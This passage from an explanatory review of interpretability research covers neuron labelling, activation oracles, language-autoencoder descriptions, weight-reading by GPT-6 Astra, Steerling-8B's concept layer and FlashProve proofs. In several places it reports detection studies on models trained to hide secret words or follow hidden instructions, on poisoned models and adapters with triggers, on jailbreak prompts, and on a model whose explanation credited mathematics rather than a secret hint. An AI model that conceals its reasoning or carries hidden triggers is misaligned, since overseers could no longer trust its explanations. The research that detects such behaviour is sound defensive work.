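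They regard their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and they did not test transcoders. Ladner and Althoff cite two other findings that support a similar conclusion. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights receive label scores similar to those for trained models, and two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features.

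### Reading the model's own neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that neurons are easier to understand than the 2023 studies suggested. If he is right, researchers could avoid these problems by reading neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the opposite view. He co-discovered the circuit that introduced superposition in image models, and he started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons.

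Cammarata now thinks most neurons that seem arbitrary respond to a group of related things. He calls the process that produces them recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires offshoots as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata believes it detects a pointed V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

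Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, can produce negative as well as positive activations, and a pole is one of these two sides. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and says that the figures depend on how many of the weaker activations one examines and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones concern sea voyages in general and steam engines.

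The newsletter thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* allows a fairer comparison within one model. It reports that the 1.7 per cent came from GPT-2 XL, and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons. Sampling error on the 70 per cent is only about four percentage points either way, but judging what counts as one main meaning adds much more uncertainty.

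Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that judgement. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports a further worry, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a harmless label could do something quite different in combination with others.

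Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI may have had a commercial interest, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

Reading neurons directly makes δ irrelevant, because no replacement network is used. The remaining uncertainty is in the description of each neuron, which researchers can test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did so in November with another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They found that most neurons had either a single function or one dominant function, though some were polysemantic.

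Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations. But the loss is an average, so the weak activations could still matter a lot in a few cases. A proof would have to account for all the weak activations, as Gross and colleagues had to account for parts of their transformers that seemed to do nothing.

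Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions, which AI agents had written, by giving them to another language model. This second model distinguished texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since the description "Colorado" would pass it even if the neuron responded to only some mentions of Colorado. In a harder test, the second model predicted how strongly a neuron activated at each token in passages where the neuron was highly active. Using these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. So even for strong activations, the descriptions left out something that the model being explained uses.

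Part of the dispute may come from judging neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for questions about both a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing one fact usually requires changing many neurons, so a label for each neuron does not by itself show how the model recalls a fact.

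*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests the use of neurons for safety work on open-weight models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

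## Language models that explain other models

AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and another language model graded them. Researchers also train language models to answer questions about a network's activations, and some have asked an off-the-shelf model to read a network's weights. These explanations depend entirely on the model that writes them, which can produce a plausible answer without using any data from the network.

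### Labelling features automatically

To label a feature automatically, a program collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model describes what they have in common. A second model, called a simulator, then uses only the description to predict the feature's activations on new texts. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) labelled 32,768 features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and scored a random sample of 400.

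Suppose the lender has a language model label the toy network's first unit, ReLU(x1 − x2). The applicants who activate it most all have high incomes and low debts, so the label might be "high income". If the simulator predicts an activation proportional to income, its predictions have a correlation of 0.61 with the true activations over all possible applicants, even though the label leaves out debt. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicted half of every true activation would get a perfect score.

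The score measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active. It doesn't test what the feature does to the output, or whether the label holds for unusual texts outside the sample. Labels can also be too narrow. When a prompt implied that the user was male, two of the features that Huang and colleagues list as relevant had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Asking questions about activations

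An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to explain. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector, followed by a question in ordinary English. After the copy's second layer, they add the vector v to the copy's own activation h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

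h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle's training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions in a model's system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, a task that needs no labelled data.

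The researchers tested the oracle on models whose secrets they knew. Twenty models had learned to play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind. A much simpler method has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat it on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

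Most of the oracle's answers in the Taboo test were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that it often guesses because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

Huang and colleagues tried to make the answers easier to check. In their predictive concept decoder, an encoder reduces each token's activations to its 16 most active features, and a decoder answers questions from those features without seeing the original activations. They trained both parts on 72 million tokens of web text by having the decoder predict how passages continued. They then trained the decoder on questions about what a model assumes about its users, such as their marital status.

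One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When a prompt disguised the harmful request as a dream, the decoder identified the request from the model's activations 50 per cent of the time. Every other method, including asking the model itself what had happened, succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. In another test, the model received a secret hint containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When it was asked afterwards, its explanations tended to credit clever mathematics rather than the hint, which the trained decoders usually revealed.

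Restricting the decoder to 16 features makes its answers easier to trace, but it can also remove information the decoder needs. On another type of jailbreak, lifting the restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the most accurate version was also the hardest to inspect.

The features don't always show whether the decoder's answer is right, either. When the Llama model refused 50 harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 cases, one of the most active features had a label about legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues treat as independent support. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the feature may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. Testing the feature on harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

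There was better evidence for the decoder's explanation of an arithmetic mistake. The model often said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates, where 9/11 does come after 9/9. Earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates, so the explanation agreed with an experiment that could have contradicted it.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

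Both kinds of training depend partly on questions with known answers. Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to avoid this. In their method, one language model turns an activation vector h into a text z, and another turns the text back into a vector, AR(z). Training rewards both models for reducing the error

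‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the reconstruction test used for sparse autoencoders, except that a paragraph of English replaces the list of features. The finished versions reproduced 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true. If the first model wrote "cat" whenever an applicant had a high income, and the second learned to turn "cat" back into the right activations, the reconstruction would be perfect. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several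 neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions corresponded to something the model uses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

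### Reading or guessing?

Suppose the lender gives a language model the toy network's activations for the applicant at (0.9, 0.2), and the model answers that the applicant earns far more than they owe. The answer is correct, but the model could have worked it out from the application form. An applicant at (0.9, 0.9) is a better test, because the network approves them despite a debt as large as their income, while an explainer relying on its knowledge of lending would probably expect a refusal.

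Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether descriptions of a model's activations convey privileged information. They define this as information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They began with a benchmark of questions from earlier research about facts such as a country's currency. A Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64 per cent, and the same kind of model also scored 64 per cent when given only the original text. With a Mistral model, the text-only version scored 68 per cent and the version that read activations scored 61.

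They also showed how an explainer could succeed without privileged information. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had another model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 82 per cent on the currency questions, and the activation reader scored 79 per cent. So the activations contained enough of the original text to explain the activation reader's success on this task.

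For a stricter test, Li and colleagues taught a model made-up facts about imaginary people, so that an explainer couldn't answer from general knowledge. The explainers that read activations scored zero on all six kinds of fact. Li and colleagues then taught the facts to the explainer instead of the model under study. The explainer gave the "right" answer 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the kind of fact. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses. But whether the explainer guessed or remembered the answers, it could not have read them in the model under study, which had never learned the facts.

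Karvonen and colleagues replied with a similar test. They trained models on shuffled facts about 100 imaginary people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for an untrained explainer, about 14 per cent for the open models' oracles and 35 per cent for an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore extract some information that isn't in the prompt. But the open models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so for facts that a model will state, asking it works far better. Some of the facts that the oracles missed may have been hard to find in the activations by any method.

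Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, addressed the objection by changing the training data. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it questions about the second. They tried to choose questions that would be hard to answer from reading the first part alone. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They say that oracles still hallucinate often, and that in many settings people can learn the same things by reading the model's reasoning.

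They also found that some earlier tests had underestimated the oracles. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability, relative to "No", when the model was sycophantic. Ranking one sycophantic case and one ordinary case by this relative probability would put them in the right order about 83 per cent of the time.

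More training on the model under investigation can make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) returned to the Taboo game, with secret words such as "leaf" and "moon". When the players were trained purely to give hints, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for one trained on a player with a different secret word and 35 per cent for one trained on a player with the same word. The word was still detectable in this last oracle's own activations, but the oracle usually didn't say it. One possible reason is that a word present throughout training never helps to distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

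### GPT-6 Astra reads the weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave the model the weights of small networks as plain text and asked what the networks did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, summarises their results. Astra named the game that each of four networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. It described the shapes as outlines, although the generators draw them filled in. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two small language models was sycophantic.

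Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated some of these experiments over three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra again named the game in all 12 attempts. It did no better than chance after they shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. But the first layer of such a network is close to a map of where each object appears on the board, and people can see the same thing in a simple heatmap.

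Researchers trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could identify more than the map. One was Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. It called another game Frogger in all three attempts, although the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it.

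Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra pairs of language models or adapters (small sets of weights that change a model's behaviour) and asked which was malicious. The poisoned models produced gibberish whenever the input contained a particular trigger word. Astra could read files but not run code. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well as Astra by tossing a coin.

| Task | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model | Chance of matching Astra by guessing |
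|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned after training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 17 of 32 at best | No better than chance | 43% |

All ten runs behind the first result used the same poisoned model, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. Astra picked the right model because some very rare tokens showed signs of training, but it wrongly concluded that these tokens were the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the attackers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. An attack with more ordinary gibberish might not leave this clue. Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any of these tasks.

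Its most complete explanation was of a network that Astra had written to play the game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the weights into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A program is easier to check than a description in English, since anyone can run it beside the network, and a verifier could try to prove that the two always choose the same move. But only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Networks trained in the normal way use nearly all their weights and are much harder to translate.

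Size may be a further limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Astra named games from even larger networks, but recognising a layout is easier than working out everything a network computes.

### What a successful edit proves

Takehi and colleagues' best-known experiment was on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit. Astra, which could use Python and run the model up to 50 times, traced the loops to a direction in two of the model's layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) that the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of answers that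 reached the length limit fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent, so the edit mainly let the model finish its answers. The same approach produced no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely looped.

Editing a model tests an explanation better than judging how convincing the explanation sounds, because the edit can fail. If Astra had chosen an irrelevant direction, changing it would probably not have stopped the loops. Goworek and colleagues relied on other people's audits for this experiment, and one audit found that the gain shrank sharply when the model's answers were sampled differently.

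But a different edit can have the same effect. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used ordinary gradient-based training to find a change to 4,096 weights in the first three layers, which also stopped the loops. Astra's edit replaces part of a weight matrix W with

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is the direction that Astra identified. If u has length 1, this reverses the matrix's output in that direction and makes it five times as large. The other edit adds a nearly constant vector and leaves the activations' alignment with u almost unchanged. The model can therefore stop looping while u stays as active as before. Astra's edit also rarely ended the loops when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, although it did at the much longer limit that Takehi and colleagues used.

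In the toy network, switching off the second unit lowers the score at (0.9, 0.9) from 0.8 to 0, which supports the explanation that this unit causes the approval. But subtracting 0.4 from every score would also turn the approval into a refusal, without showing what caused the approval. It would also lower the score of an applicant at (0.5, 0.2) from 0.6 to 0.2, so that applicant would be refused too. A successful edit shows that changing those weights is enough to change the behaviour on the tested inputs, but not that the weights were the only cause or that other behaviour stayed the same.

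### Error rates in new cases

Explainer models can be used on models far larger than formal proofs can handle. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Anthropic used its autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Explainer models can also answer questions that nobody has expressed as a specification. However, the user gets an error rate measured on examples with known answers instead of a proof, and has to judge whether that rate applies to a new example.

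Success rates in the Taboo tests vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, Bauer and colleagues report 46.6 per cent, and Bersia and Gaintseva's best figure was 94 per cent. They used different models, words and activations, so the figures don't measure progress. But an auditor with a new model wouldn't know which rate to expect. Researchers also planted these secrets deliberately, so the rates may not apply to a secret that arose by accident.

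Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the oracle the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agree. This raised accuracy on accepted answers to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of questions got one. Out of 1,000 questions, an auditor would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 without a verdict. The check also misses errors that the oracle makes every time, such as failing to report a word it has learned to ignore.

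An unreliable answer can still be useful if it leads to evidence that people can check separately. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

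## Steerling-8B, a model with concepts built in

Guide Labs tried to build the explanation into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model it released in February 2026, instead of explaining the model after it was finished. Near the end of its computation, the model divides its activations among concepts, about a quarter of which were named before training began. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data, but only the link to concepts is based on an exact formula.

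### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In the original 2020 design by Koh and colleagues, the second step is a weighted sum. For example, a lender could train a network to estimate "ability to repay" and "job security" from an application form, and calculate the score as twice the first plus the second. If an applicant's values are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 1.5, with 1.2 from ability to repay and 0.3 from job security.

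The first step requires training examples labelled with the concepts. The model also can't use any information that the concepts leave out, which is a serious restriction for a language model. Later designs therefore added unlabelled concepts, which the model learns during training. Steerling-8B has both labelled and unlabelled concepts.

### How the model divides an output

Steerling-8B writes by filling in masked tokens, 64 at a time, instead of working strictly from left to right. For each position, its ordinary layers produce a list of 4,096 activations, h. Most language models calculate the next token directly from such a list. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

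h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + uₘUₘ

The first part comes from n = 33,732 concepts that Guide Labs supplied, and the second from m = 101,196 that the model discovered. Each K or U is a direction learned in training, and each k or u is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active the concept is. The residual, ε, is the rest of h. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 most active supplied concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones, to keep explanations short.

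The model then scores every token y in its vocabulary using a list of weights, W_y:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Supplied concept i therefore contributes exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the score. Reading off this number takes no second model and no approximation.

### What the exact division leaves open

The division would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual makes up any difference. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 1.5, of which "ability to repay" contributes 1.2 and the residual 0.3. If the lender replaced that concept with the applicant's star sign and gave it an arbitrary contribution of 0.9, the residual would become 0.6 and the total would still be 1.5.

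A post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's activations to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its output. This is partly right. Changing a concept's value while keeping the residual fixed changes the score by exactly the amount the formula predicts. But the earlier layers may already have determined which token will score highest, in which case the concept layer only restates their result in terms of concepts.

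The share of the score left in the residual therefore matters. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute contributions of the three parts and find that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total in the base model and 89.3 per cent after the company trained it to follow instructions. Over a tenth of the total therefore bypasses the concepts, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The concepts' share also includes the discovered concepts, which had no labels in training. Removing the residual raises the share to 100 per cent by construction, but when Madsen and colleagues tried this, the model's performance suffered so much that they kept the residual.

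The share can also hide cancellation between contributions. If the supplied concepts contribute 5, the discovered ones −4 and the residual 0.5, the score is 1.5. The residual is a third of that score, but by the paper's measure concepts account for 95 per cent.

The formula does not explain how the model arrives at h. The concept layer contains about 4 per cent of the parameters, and nearly all the others are used before it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. They say they offer a guarantee for specified questions and do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

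Steerling-8B's developers use Integrated Gradients to connect an output to the prompt. It is one of the methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Their baseline is the mask that stands for a missing token, which is a better choice than a list of zeros because the model has learned to work with masked tokens. But Integrated Gradients also uses points partway between the mask and the real token, and the model was never trained on such blends.

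### Where the labels come from

Other models largely determined Steerling-8B's supplied concepts, although dividing a score among concepts doesn't require a second model. Guide Labs had Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, write about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags into clusters, and Mistral named the clusters and merged near-duplicates. The company then trained an annotator, based on a small Qwen model, to label about 11 billion passages.

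Mistral also rated how well the annotator's labels fit passages the annotator had not trained on. The average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that a concept is weakly present and 3 that it is moderately present. In related checks, humans gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. Even so, many of the labels used to train Steerling-8B describe a passage only loosely.

Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. In 55 per cent of responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing their source. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of words. But the words came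 from the labelled passages, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show that a variable inside the model has the meaning of its label.

Two other tests do concern the model. In the first, Mistral rated how well each label matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average for the base model was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partially represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. This test measures how a concept affects the output, but not whether it activates in the right places.

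The paper's measure of detection is the concept loss, which is 0.002 (rounded) for the base model. This is weak evidence that the model detects the right concepts, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. Passages in the annotator's own test had about eight concepts each. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

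In the second test, Madsen and colleagues steered the model with the directions of 72 random concepts. A language model rated how present the concept was in the text on a scale from 0 to 2. The score was 0.03 without steering and 1.07 with it, so steering with many of the directions produces the labeled concept. Putting the label and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and produced much more fluent text.

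Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. They then trained the model to respond to the additions, partly by rewarding tokens typical of the concept, and the score rose to 1.25. Having a named direction in the architecture was evidently not enough to make steering reliable.

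The discovered concepts were named only after training, so their names are post-hoc explanations, like the labels on a sparse autoencoder's features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes separate concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters.

### Concept leakage

A concept's value may convey information that even a well-chosen label leaves out, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The formula would correctly predict the effect of changing this concept, but the label "sports" would be incomplete.

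Leakage is possible because a label is either yes or no, while a concept's value can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a lender's model gives "ability to repay" a value of 0.9 for solvent applicants in cities and 0.8 for those in the countryside, both consistent with the label "yes". If the lender approves only applicants with a value above 0.85, it will refuse every solvent applicant from the countryside. The model's explanation will attribute each refusal to ability to repay, which is arithmetically correct but doesn't reveal that the applicant's address decided the outcome.

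The usual remedy is to replace the model's own estimates with the correct labels during training, so that the final step can't learn to rely on anything hidden in the estimates. Steerling-8B's training began this way, but Guide Labs gradually reduced the rate of replacement to half. In an experiment with a smaller model of about a billion parameters, reducing it further made the concepts' top tokens match their labels less well and did not improve performance. This result is consistent with the concepts taking on other information, but the experiment did not measure leakage directly.

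The company nevertheless reduced the rate to zero in the next stage of training, because the finished model has to work without correct labels. The match between tokens and labels didn't fall this time, but the data and several other settings had changed too.

Steerling-8B has two further defences. The discovered concepts and the residual can carry unlabelled information in place of the supplied concepts, and a penalty applies when discovered concepts duplicate supplied ones. But the penalty adjusts only the discovered concepts, so it cannot remove hidden information from a supplied one. The penalty also detects only linear relationships. For example, a number spread evenly around zero has no linear correlation with its square, even though the number determines the square.

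A direct test would take passages with the same "sports" label and check whether the concept's exact value predicts gender. None of the paper's four interpretability measures does this. The closest one measures overlap between supplied and discovered concepts. It fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 in the stage that trained the model to follow instructions.

### How capable the model is

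Guide Labs says Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The table gives average benchmark scores from Madsen and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
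| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B reaches 89 per cent of that, so the claim is accurate. After instruction training, which prepares a model for use as an assistant, the others average 45.4 and Steerling-8B reaches only 74 per cent of that. The comparison models are also fairly old, dating from 2023 to 2025.

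These scores don't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and computing power. To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. They concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. But the models without the layer were trained with at most about 1/760 of the computing power used for Steerling-8B, so the conclusion is an extrapolation for a model of this size. Their curve for models with the layer predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

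No outside group appears to have measured whether the model's explanations are accurate. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, the engineer Morishige (2026) describes running the model on an Nvidia DGX Spark computer and testing steering. The Guide Labs software package lets anyone run the model but doesn't include the training code needed to repeat the company's experiments.

### Tracing an output to training data

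Guide Labs now makes a more modest claim about training data. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) said that the system can trace an output to "specific training documents that shaped it". The August paper says that the system finds training passages similar to the output and does not claim that they influenced it.

The search works on passages of the output rather than single tokens:

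1. Steerling-8B processes a passage of its output, and the system averages the resulting activations into one list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts that list into 1,024 numbers.
3. The system compares them with an index of about 11 billion training passages, which an embedding model from the Qwen family has also converted into lists of 1,024 numbers, and returns the closest matches.

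This part of the explanation therefore depends on secondary models. Madsen and colleagues argue that similarity scores necessarily reflect how a model represents its data if the same encoder is used for both retrieval and prediction. Steerling-8B doesn't meet that condition, because a different model produced the index. If the small network converts an output badly, the search may return passages that Steerling-8B does not represent as similar.

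They checked the index by searching it for 1,000 of the training passages it contains. The right passage was among the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time, which shows that compressing the index did little damage to the search. However, the queries were already in the index's format, so the check did not involve Steerling-8B or the small network.

A search for the nearest passages also returns something for every output, even a false statement that no training document contains. And a document can closely resemble an answer without having contributed to it, for instance if the model had already learned the same fact from many others. To find out whether a document shaped an answer, Guide Labs would have to retrain the model without that document or estimate the effect of doing so. Madsen and colleagues consider the classical estimation method infeasible at this scale.

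## FlashProve and the gap between a proof and a running system

Steerling-8B's explanations only help a customer if Steerling-8B wrote the answer. Someone who uses a model over the internet normally can't check that. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the reply, and the text might still look competent. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Anthropic developed it with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare.

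FlashProve proves that a given model produced a given output, which is the first of the four statements a lender might mean by "we can prove how our model works". This is still useful to an auditor. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a safety evaluation may no longer be valid if the developer has since modified the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

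### How a reply gets its proof

The procedure has three steps:

1. Commitment. The provider calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. Proof. The provider runs the model on the text, records the intermediate results, and constructs a proof that they follow from the committed weights.
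3. Checking. The customer runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof. This requires neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

The proof has to be much shorter than the calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 intermediate results and one is false, a customer who checks 20 of them at random has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, says that FlashProve uses Reed-Solomon codes, which spread an error across many values. Such a code treats the 1,000 numbers as points on a polynomial of degree below 1,000 and calculates, say, 1,000 further points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than 999 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes more than half of the 2,000 values. The proof system encodes the rules of the calculation in a similar way, so a modest number of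 random checks is very likely to reveal a false step. The provider must commit to the encoded values before it learns which ones will be checked.

This can work for a very large model because the proof concerns a single calculation. A formal verifier has to allow for every unit that could be either on or off. In a completed calculation, each unit's state is known, so the provider only has to prove that each step was correct. The work therefore grows roughly with the amount of arithmetic instead of the number of possible cases.

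For the toy network, a lender could prove, without revealing the weights, that the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) scored 1.5. The applicant would not learn whether income or debt mattered more, or whether a slightly higher debt would have changed the decision. They couldn't calculate the gradient either, because the weights are secret.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

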